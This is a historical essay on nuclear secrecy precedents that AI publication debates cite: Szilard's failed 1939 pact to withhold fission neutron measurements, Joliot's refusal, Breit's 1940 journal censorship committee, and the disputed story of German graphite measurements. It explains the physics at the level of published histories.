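# Nuclear secrecy precedents for AI: Szilard's self-censorship, the Smyth Report and the Progressive case

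## Fission and the kinds of knowledge there were to hide

Nuclear secrecy is the practice of withholding knowledge about the release of energy from atomic nuclei, mainly so that rivals take longer to build weapons with it. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States tried, on their own initiative, to keep their results on uranium out of the journals. In August 1945, shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it had made the atomic bomb. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. People who argue about artificial intelligence now cite these episodes as precedents, because AI developers also have to choose what to publish, and because learning that something works may be enough to prompt a competitor to attempt it.

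In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner in Sweden and Otto Frisch in Denmark, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. One split releases a lot of energy for a single atom, but far too little to be useful. Physicists cared because the splitting nucleus might also release neutrons, called secondary neutrons. If those split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, the process sustains itself or grows in a chain reaction.

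The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for such a reaction for years. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) recounts that he applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and wanted the British Admiralty to keep it secret, before anyone knew which element would work. When news of fission reached New York in early 1939, he guessed that the element was uranium and persuaded Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to start experiments at once.

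Ordinary uranium is a poor fuel because about 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split readily. (Isotopes are variants of one element that differ in mass but hardly at all in chemistry.) Fission releases fast neutrons, and as they slow down they pass through a range of speeds at which uranium-238 is especially likely to absorb them. A reactor can still run on natural uranium if it uses a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons through collisions before they reach uranium again.

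A bomb needs a much faster reaction, and for that its builders must either separate the uranium-235 from the rest, which is hard because the two isotopes are chemically the same, or use plutonium. Plutonium forms in a reactor after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Since it is a different element, chemists can separate it by chemical means. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, set all of this out for the public. (That is the formal title of the Smyth Report.)

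### Why one number was worth hiding

*Statement Of The Problem*, the second chapter of Smyth's account, treats the chain reaction as a competition for neutrons. A neutron released by fission can escape the uranium, be absorbed by uranium without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause another fission. Only another fission keeps the reaction going.

If each fission releases an average of v secondary neutrons, and a share p of them cause another fission, then each fission leads to an average of v × p new fissions. The reaction grows if v × p is greater than 1, which means p must be greater than 1/v.

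Engineers can change p by using a bigger mass of uranium, which loses proportionately fewer neutrons through its surface, and by using a moderator and purer materials, which reduce losses to absorption. They have very little control over v, which is a property of the nucleus, although it rises with the speed of the incoming neutron. At the start of 1939 nobody had measured v.

According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the Columbia group then estimated v, the average number of neutrons released per fission, at about 2. Half of those neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain the reaction, which made a chain reaction look only just possible. A French team under Frédéric Joliot put v between 3 and 4, which lowered the required share to between 25 and 33 percent. Weart gives the true value as about 2.5, for a threshold of 40 percent. *Identifying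 Inconsistencies in Fission Product Yield Evaluations with Prompt Neutron Emission* (2017), a modern comparison of nuclear data, gives about 2.4 for uranium-235 struck by slow neutrons, which puts the threshold just under 42 percent.

These differences compound with each round of fission. Suppose 45 percent of the secondary neutrons in some arrangement of uranium and moderator cause another fission, and follow 1,000 fissions through ten rounds. If v is 2, each round is nine-tenths the size of the one before, and the tenth has about 350 fissions. With the same uranium and engineering, the tenth round has about 3,250 if v is 2.5, and about 94,000 if v is 3.5, the middle of the French range. Without a good value for v, a physicist was mostly guessing whether the engineering was worth attempting.

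Getting a good value was hard. An experimenter has to fire a flood of neutrons at uranium to provoke a few fissions, and then pick out from that flood the few neutrons that the fissions add. Few laboratories had the equipment, and fewer had thought to look. According to Weart, the French estimate, once in print in April 1939, convinced many physicists that a uranium chain reaction was a real possibility. (The estimate was too high, so the number that did the persuading was an error, in the encouraging direction.)

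Still, hiding v could not stop competent scientists with the right materials from measuring it for themselves. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's 1993 handbook on classification, uses v as its example of this kind of secret. Quist takes the distinction from the physicist Louis Ridenour, who explained it to a Senate committee in February 1946. If I think of a number and refuse to tell you, you have no way of finding it out, but you can work out how much uranium-235 a bomb requires even if I know the amount and won't tell you.

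Keeping a fact of nature secret therefore delays its discovery by others, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the fact is to find and whether anyone else is looking. Quist describes scientific secrets as diffuse, meaning that they usually take long reports to convey and only other scientists can follow them. The value of v was unusual in that it would have fitted in a telegram, though only specialists would have understood its significance.

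### Four kinds of knowledge

No single piece of knowledge, including v, was the secret of the bomb. Weart makes this point by listing the discoveries that led to the weapon, split into those that were published and those that were not.

The published findings include the making of artificial radioactivity in 1934 and the discovery of fission in December 1938. Three more are dated March 1939: fission releases neutrons, it releases two or three of them, and uranium-235 is the isotope responsible. "Two or three" is a simplification, because researchers in New York and Paris disagreed on the number.

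The first unpublished finding was that a reactor would run if somebody could find a suitable moderator. Szilard reached this conclusion between June 1939 and February 1940, and so did Joliot's team in France, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several groups in the Soviet Union. Three more unpublished findings followed in the spring of 1940. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon would serve as the moderator. Louis Turner at Princeton saw that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In Britain, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that it was possible to isolate enough uranium-235 for an explosive.

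Scientists in four countries reached the first of these unpublished conclusions without help from one another's papers, so keeping it out of the journals cannot have protected much. Weart names a single group for each of the three conclusions from 1940, so withholding those had a better chance of making a difference.

Someone who had the complete list in the summer of 1940 would still have been far from having a weapon. *Statement Of The Problem* compares the step from a controlled chain reaction to a working power source or explosive with the step from the discovery of fire to the manufacture of a steam locomotive. Most of what they lacked was also knowledge, but of other kinds. It helps to separate four of these, because secrecy works differently on each.

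The first kind of knowledge is that a thing can be done at all. In 1939 people knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, but nobody knew that it was until the United States had one that worked. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, found it was common knowledge that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. It also found that nuclear physicists thought the prospect too distant to examine carefully, and expected any such weapon to be the next generation's work.

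The next kind of knowledge is which route works, such as which moderator to use or whether to pursue plutonium. Another chapter of Quist's handbook, *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, lists ten ways a disclosure can help a rival. Several involve this kind of knowledge, such as revealing the principle behind an achievement, or which methods succeed, which fail and which is best. The chapter repeats an estimate that a certain type of American warhead cost about $10 million to develop, and that an adversary who knew the successful approach could have developed it for about $2 million. This is a single figure from a 1977 article in a trade journal for classification officers, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

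Another kind of knowledge is detailed data and designs, meaning measured constants, operating conditions and engineering drawings. Most people picture these when they hear of atomic secrets, and Quist considers classification particularly useful for them. A rival can eventually rediscover all of them, but only through a great deal of work.

The last category is the skill and materials needed to build a bomb. Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which documents do not fully convey. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, follows Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in defining it as knowledge that nobody has made explicit and that perhaps nobody can. In her example, Iranian engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges (the machines that separate uranium isotopes) but still lost a number of them before tracing the failures to technicians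 assembling the parts with bare hands.

By 1940 the United States had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists other requirements: physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, and institutions capable of running a very large construction project. He calls the list incomplete. Little of this is information, so a censor cannot withhold most of it, though a government can restrict exports.

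People have disagreed since 1945 about which kind of knowledge matters most. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told a congressional committee that October that the established scientific facts had never been secret, and that other nations could solve the hundreds of development problems if they spent the money and time. He thought the biggest class of secrets was the skill of American workers and managers, which no other country would acquire quickly. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel argued instead that the most important thing to know about a technology is probably that it exists, because other governments can then start their own programs with confidence. Quist cites both the panel and a chemist who sided with Groves. The two views can be reconciled, because proof that a weapon works mostly affects whether a rival starts a program, while skill and materials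 mostly affect when the rival finishes.

### Information hazards and feasibility leaks

All of this concerns what the philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He sorts these hazards partly by what spreads.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without the details, as when the idea of using fission for a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in print, because a would-be attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can have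 the same effect, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. He leaves open how these harms compare with the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

He also remarks that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that others will succeed in copying it. In this report, a feasibility leak is a disclosure that something can be done, but not how, whether by announcement, demonstration or silence. It differs from the spread of an idea. The idea of atomic bombs had been public for decades, since H. G. Wells had put them in a novel by 1914 and newspapers discussed uranium explosives in 1939. The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world that such a bomb worked. Silence is the least obvious way to leak feasibility, but an attentive outsider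 may draw conclusions when an active field of research stops publishing.

The people who made the decisions in the table below dealt with different mixtures of this knowledge and had very different powers. Szilard and his friends could only persuade others, and sought a pact among laboratories to withhold results. The officials behind the Smyth Report had wartime control over everything in it, and drew up rules for what to release. The government lawyers of 1979 had a statute and its born-secret doctrine, which classifies information on nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

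| Date | Who | What | By what means | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 1939 | Szilard, Fermi and colleagues in the United States | Withheld measurements of secondary neutrons | A voluntary pact, which the French team declined to join | A few weeks |
| 1940 onward | American physicists, with a review committee under Gregory Breit from June | Withheld sensitive papers on fission | Self-censorship, with the agreement of journal editors | Until after the war, according to Byers |
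| August 1945 | The US government | Released a general account of the bomb project and left out many details | An official publication, the Smyth Report | The release was permanent; much information on weapon design and production was still classified in 1993, according to Quist |
| 1979 | The US government and a federal judge | Withheld a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb | A court order against publication | Less than a year |

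## The 1939 attempt to keep fission results unpublished

Szilard first tried to keep the chain reaction secret through a patent he applied for in 1934. Patents are normally published, but British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and ask for secrecy. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he had read Wells's novel about atomic bombs, knew what a chain reaction would mean, and saw this as the only way to keep his patent from the public. It stayed secret from 1936 until 1949.

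Secrecy may not have been the patent's only purpose. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted British officials to look closely at the idea and pay for research, which they didn't do. MIRI's *New report* summarizes Grace's longer study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. It leaves Szilard's motive open and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military.

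Szilard had little to hide, because he knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. In December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent, since he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the request.

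In 1935 Szilard made a proposal much closer to what he would try in 1939. He suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with one another. He told another professor that this would take something like a conspiracy of scientists. He also predicted, correctly, that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

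The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. Weart reports that they thought the chain reaction wouldn't work (and it wouldn't have, by the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind), suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents, and considered secrecy contrary to science.

### From "Nuts!" to the *Physical Review*

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton. He wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot at once, because he thought they were the most likely to realize that fission might release neutrons, but he caught a fever and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction on his own and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Ord says that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each reached the idea independently within about a week of one another.

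It was already too late to keep the idea secret, so Szilard could only hope to hide the measurements of whether fission released neutrons and how many.

Szilard sent his warning to Fermi through Isidor Rabi, another physicist at Columbia, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" In a transcript filed with his draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1960), Szilard describes going with Rabi to ask why. Fermi told them that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

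Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. So they could have disagreed about what to do even if they agreed on the ten percent estimate.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot, who had earlier offered him the use of a high-voltage laboratory in Paris (Joliot 1937). Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back papers and whether to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not decided yet, and he would send a cable if they did.

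Szilard's letter to Joliot was a weak request for secrecy because he did not actually ask for anything. He called the letter a precaution and hoped it would prove unnecessary. He also told Joliot that Fermi was working on the measurement and might be the first to get a reliable answer, which could have encouraged Joliot, a competitor, to speed up rather than slow down.

Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for a refugee colleague, but he did not mention secrecy. In Paris, Szilard must have seemed to be speaking only for himself, and nobody there answered him.

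The French already expected others to beat them to discoveries. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (1964), Kowarski, one of Joliot's two closest collaborators, remembered watching Joliot demonstrate fission on 26 January. When Kowarski congratulated him on a first-rate discovery, Joliot said he was quite sure somebody had already made it elsewhere. Frisch had indeed done so in Copenhagen, and several American laboratories repeated Frisch's experiment that same day.

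Joliot, Kowarski and their colleague Hans Halban then looked for secondary neutrons with two different experiments. According to Kowarski, one gave its result eight days before Fermi's and the other eight days after.

At Columbia, Szilard worked with the physicist Walter Zinn. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium, which produces slow neutrons when placed inside a block of beryllium. If slow neutrons went into uranium and fast ones came out, the fast ones had to come from fission. The two men detected fast neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March. Fermi's group also found them, with a different experiment.

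German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to the morality of science, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay printing.

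The agreement had hardly begun when they learned that *Nature*, the British journal, had printed a note from Joliot's team reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the important number, neutrons per fission, was still unpublished. He also argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, its physicists would know Joliot's results without him knowing theirs, so Joliot would eventually have to agree to withhold his too.

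This is a good argument if the laboratories want knowledge, since a laboratory that reads everything and publishes nothing can only gain on the others. But it works as a threat only if the other side can't easily find out what you are hiding, and Joliot's team could measure the number itself, which it did within weeks. Scientists also want credit, which goes to whoever publishes first. Fermi was not persuaded, but he agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

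### The cable of 31 March

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to arrange the pact that would make his decision easy. On 31 March they sent a cable to Halban in Paris. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, signed it because he was a close friend of Halban's. The same day Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading physicist in Britain, about what he called a "remote but not negligible chance" of grave misuse in Europe.

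The plan improved on the one from 1935. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish the date of each discovery and protect the author's credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the authors would circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark so that they could build on one another's work.

The plan addressed two of the main reasons scientists publish, to get credit and to see other people's results in return. It did much less for scientists who needed a public success to raise money. It also had no clear end, because printing would wait until it was certain that there were no harmful consequences to fear, and the cable did not specify who would judge that or how.

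The friends quickly collected agreements. Blackett and John Cockcroft, another prominent British physicist, promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also seen some neutrons from uranium, promised to withhold its future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois joined the effort.

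John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, was perhaps the most useful recruit. He saw nearly every important American physics paper before it was published, so he could put any newcomer to the subject in touch with the group.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, also agreed, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. He thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to keep really important results from military experts, and the matter was already public. He drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him before publishing anything on the subject, but apparently did not mail it at once.

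The objections to secrecy were also a matter of principle. According to Ord, Bohr believed that science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes, and saw secrecy as a grave threat to that. Ord fairly points out that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, since they were defending the right to publish their own hard-won discoveries, but this doesn't make the principle wrong.

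The discovery of fission is a decent argument for open publication. In Kowarski's account, Irène Curie, Joliot's wife, produced a result on uranium that did not fit Hahn and Meitner's theory. Hahn called it nonsense, spent six months trying to disprove it, and found instead that uranium splits. If she had shown her result only to trusted friends, Hahn might not have seen it.

Szilard could reply that criticism also works within a small group. Later in 1939, he and Fermi believed they had shown that ordinary water and uranium would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek visited and explained their mistake.

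### Why Joliot refused

The French sent a discouraging reply around 5 April. They had received Szilard's letter but not the promised cable. They found the proposal of 31 March very reasonable but too late, because they had learned that the American news agency Science Service had told the press on 24 February about the work at Carnegie.

This was a misunderstanding. The Carnegie group had seen delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments emit over several seconds. The neutrons that mattered for the chain reaction come from the fission itself. But a Science Service release of 16 March had described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. The French very likely saw the release, which seemed to show that they had lost the race and that the secret was out.

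Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie results were harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate. He asked Joliot whether he was inclined to delay his papers too, or thought that everything should now be published. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and that his opinion was to publish now. (Szilard had, after all, asked for his opinion.)

The news agency's error can't be the whole explanation, because Joliot did not change his mind when Szilard corrected it. Weart collected the other reasons from the French physicists' later accounts.

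One was principle, as Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. But he did not treat this as an absolute rule. He and his colleagues stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September, and they were willing to patent their ideas.

Joliot's fear of being beaten to a discovery probably mattered more. He and Irène Curie had nearly discovered both the neutron and the positron, but both times somebody else explained what they had seen. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart describes Joliot dancing around the room when he and Curie found artificial radioactivity, because this time they were not too late. If he had joined a pact not to publish, he would have risked being late again, relying on a promise from people he hardly knew.

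Joliot's team expected power from reactors much sooner than bombs, and worried that they would have trouble raising money to develop it if others published first. This was a reasonable worry in France, where scientists had spent years courting ministers, philanthropists and industrialists. The team later offered a share in its patents to Union Minière, the Belgian company that owned the uranium mines of the Congo, in exchange for uranium.

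They also did not believe that everyone would comply. Nobody had made a pact like this before, and the proposal seemed to them to come from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. The cable of 31 March mentioned "various physicists" who had agreed to delay their papers, and attempts to enlist Blackett and the theorist Paul Dirac. It did not name Fermi or Bohr, the people most likely to impress Joliot.

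Szilard's silence made this worse. He had promised in February to cable if anyone took definite steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and Kowarski recalled that the team assumed the idea had been dropped, so they published their first note. Szilard had nothing to report because his colleagues had not agreed on anything, but his silence was easy to misread.

Finally, they doubted that the pact would work even if everyone joined. Copies of papers circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely already knew why fission mattered.

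Most of this account comes from memories recorded decades later. Joliot gave a shorter explanation at the time, in a letter to Szilard dated 19 April. He wrote that he had been embarrassed, since he was certainly among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But he said that other people were working on the question, and that scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what it meant for energy. He called these the only reasons for his cable, and did not mention funding or being beaten.

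Joliot accepted an agreement in principle, on condition that it cover every laboratory able to take up the question. Taken literally, that would include Hahn's in Berlin. Szilard could not have met this condition, because the pact was meant to keep results from Germany.

### One refusal out of many

Pegram decided to publish after Joliot's refusal. He did not know how much support Szilard's friends had gathered, and one of his reasons was simply wrong. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already leaked. But Goldhaber was in the pact. Szilard had told him the results himself and sworn him to secrecy. (A conspiracy whose members don't know who else is in it will tend to make this kind of mistake.)

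Szilard gave in and cabled Joliot that Columbia would publish the papers it had been holding. The scheme failed even though almost everyone Szilard had approached had agreed to it.

This is not surprising, as a calculation with invented figures helps to show. Suppose that ten groups have to keep quiet and that each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. With twenty groups it is about 36 percent. For ten groups to have a 95 percent chance of all keeping quiet, each would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

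It is unrealistic to assume that the groups decide independently. With each group's reliability unchanged, the chance of full compliance is 95 percent if some shared circumstance makes either all ten comply or all ten publish, but only 50 percent if no two groups ever fail together. Judging how reliable the pact is therefore requires knowing how the groups' decisions depend on each other, as well as how reliable each group is.

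In 1939 the physicists' decisions about publishing depended heavily on what they saw or expected others to do. Fermi wanted to publish as soon as he saw the French note. Joliot did not want to wait because he expected others to publish. Wigner asked Dirac for his support in a letter, warning that the Americans were willing to cooperate but might suffer if scientists elsewhere did not. Each was fairly willing to keep quiet if the others would, so confidence in the pact could have spread among them, but doubt spread instead. A shared fear could push everyone towards secrecy, as it did among American physicists after the German victories of 1940.

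The attempt was even harder because they were trying to hide information. If nine groups out of ten refuse to publish a number, everybody can still read it in the tenth group's paper, whereas a buyer refused uranium by nine groups out of ten gets only a tenth of what he wanted.

### What followed the April paper

On 7 April Joliot's team sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. *Nature* was one of the journals that had been expected to help delay publication, but the pact had largely collapsed by then, and the journal printed the paper on 22 April.

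In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began his own experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the paper came out, and says a secret project at the War Office began immediately afterwards.

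Around this time, Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb program, and others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them.

MIRI concludes that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programs, which seems too strong. Weart writes of officially supported research into nuclear energy, and in the spring of 1939 nobody had a workable design for a bomb. People were still thinking of tons of natural uranium, which could not have exploded as a nuclear weapon. The paper did give physicists in Britain and Germany a reason to go to their governments.

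It is harder to say what would have happened if Joliot had kept quiet. Weart thinks the scheme nearly succeeded, and he has a point if success means getting the French to join. Few laboratories could do the measurement, and even if Columbia's lower estimate had leaked, it would have encouraged people less than the French one.

But the Germans had discovered fission, they had good physicists, and the first French note had already shown that fission released neutrons, whose number they could now measure. The *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions on the same day as the secret German meeting. A successful pact would probably have delayed the German letters by some months, but it seems unlikely to have prevented them.

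Szilard had not given up on restricting publication. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he regretted the lack of a universally accepted publication policy, but he thought the really dangerous questions had not come up yet. It might still be possible to stop certain types of papers later, as "a sort of second line of defense". In April 1940 he wrote again to ask whether the war had changed Joliot's policy. The war had changed it the previous September, but physicists in neutral countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, where Szilard had taken refuge, were still publishing on fission.

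## The physicists' censorship of 1940 and what its silence revealed

Szilard began by censoring himself. In February 1940 he finished a paper with elaborate calculations for a nuclear reactor, which concluded that one could very possibly be made to work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. Weart thinks it would have stimulated reactor work in several countries. French, German and Soviet groups were reaching the same conclusion at about the same time, so the paper would mostly have given them figures to check against their own and the news that a competitor agreed.

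Szilard wanted the government to take charge of secrecy. He and Albert Einstein had helped bring about a federal uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, and he now asked Briggs to do something about publication. He also proposed compensating physicists who had not yet made a name, since they would be making a sacrifice by not publishing. They might, he suggested, receive an addition to their university salaries from a special fund. Weart suspects that he was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. The 1939 plan had protected the date of a discovery but offered nothing to somebody who needed a job that year.

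The Briggs committee rarely met and did almost nothing. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, a Navy observer, suggested that the scientists working on uranium get together and impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Szilard got no other response, about money or anything else.

### Papers held back, and one that got through

So Szilard kept collecting papers one at a time. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. The thesis was already in proof, and Anderson was the sort of unknown young physicist Szilard had wanted the fund for.

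Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. The result mattered because carbon seemed to them the only practical moderator, and it would work only if it absorbed almost none. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. He recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" and thought the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the work secret.

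In late May Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard his paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn, in a few steps, into the fissionable element later named plutonium. According to Weart, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. There was no such effort yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

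On 15 June, the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and observed a new element, neptunium, whose formation is the first step in the process Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work on elements heavier than uranium with fission, and they had not ignored any warning.

A basic weakness of self-censorship is that an author can withhold a result only if he sees why it is dangerous, and neither Turner nor the Berkeley pair did. Szilard caught Turner's paper because Turner happened to send it to him. Somebody who understood the whole subject would have to read everything before it went to press to catch the next one.

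### Breit's committee

Physicists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley letter, and their protests helped a censorship scheme that Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun. Breit had known Szilard and Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. Unlike them, he was a member of the National Academy of Sciences. Around the beginning of June he argued for censorship at a meeting of the Academy's research council. Some members were skeptical, but the council set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of its subcommittee on uranium. He started writing to journal editors at once, on his own initiative.

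Breit asked editors to send him any paper related to fission before they printed it. His committee circulated each one by mail for comment. The journal could print the paper if the readers thought it harmless; otherwise the journal held it back, and copies went only to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or otherwise, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

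The editors agreed, as did other leading scientists. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The United States would not enter the war for another year and a half, but German troops were then pursuing what was left of the French army. Within a few weeks, without any government involvement, Breit had complete control over what American physicists published on fission.

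Journals did honor the promise of credit, at least in part. Bernstein's *Secrets* describes a report on plutonium by Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley, which discovered the element in December 1940. The *Physical Review* finally printed the report in 1946, with its original date of receipt and a note that the authors had voluntarily withheld it. The group got its priority, but about five years late, and it had to cut parts of the text to satisfy the classification rules of the day.

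Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, partly because of the war. Physicists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so Americans no longer had much reason to fear that a rival in Paris would publish first. Breit also wrote to editors as the head of an Academy subcommittee, whereas the French had thought the 1939 plan was the private project of two refugees.

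The journals probably made the biggest difference. In 1939 Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory, and a single refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Breit needed the cooperation of only a few editors to stop a paper, even if its author had never heard of the scheme or did not see why his result mattered. But Lawrence's letter shows that he could hardly have got that cooperation without the war. The *Physical Review*'s editor had already been willing to help in 1939, and that had not been enough.

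### The carbon result and German graphite

Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists did their own experiment, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also blames the German error, and adds that the Germans came to depend on a Norwegian supply of heavy water that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted.

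People now cite this story in debates about AI. Mark and Scher (2025) quote a version by the classification historian Quist in *Governing AI R&D*, which discusses whether the US government could lawfully classify AI research. If the story is right, a few physicists steered an enemy's weapons program down a worse path by not publishing one number, and censorship has rarely had so large an effect for so little effort.

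Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give good reasons to doubt it in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They went back to the reports that German physicists wrote for the Army during the war and to the records of the American graphite experiments.

Physicists express the chance that a nucleus captures a neutron as an area, as if the nucleus were a target. For carbon they use millibarns, and a larger number means that more neutrons are lost. Park and colleagues put the true value for pure carbon at about 3.2 millibarns. Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 in April 1940, and Pegram asked them to keep that figure secret. But Heisenberg had already estimated 3.0, mostly from theory, in a report of December 1939, so the Germans had the number but no experiment to confirm it.

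(Fermi's figure was lucky. He had measured commercial graphite, whose impurities should have given a higher result, and Park and colleagues think that errors in his method brought it down again. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.)

The Germans also became interested in graphite without the help of an American paper. In March 1940 Georg Joos, who had written to the Reich Ministry of Education the year before, told the Army that carbon was the most promising way to a chain reaction. He warned that the most dangerous impurity was boron, which captures neutrons so strongly that he thought only about one atom in a million was tolerable. In June Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, recommended building a machine from uranium and carbon right away.

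Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen tested graphite from Siemens in January 1941. They put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite blocks, measured how far the neutrons spread, and calculated a capture value of 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of that came from impurities, they burned some of the graphite and measured the neutron capture of the ash, which was about 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with ordinary uranium.

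The ash misled Bothe because some of the boron escapes when graphite burns. He had also heard that a colleague's analysis of similar graphite found no boron. He made a smaller error by using a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons that was about a fifth too low. The Americans used the same value.

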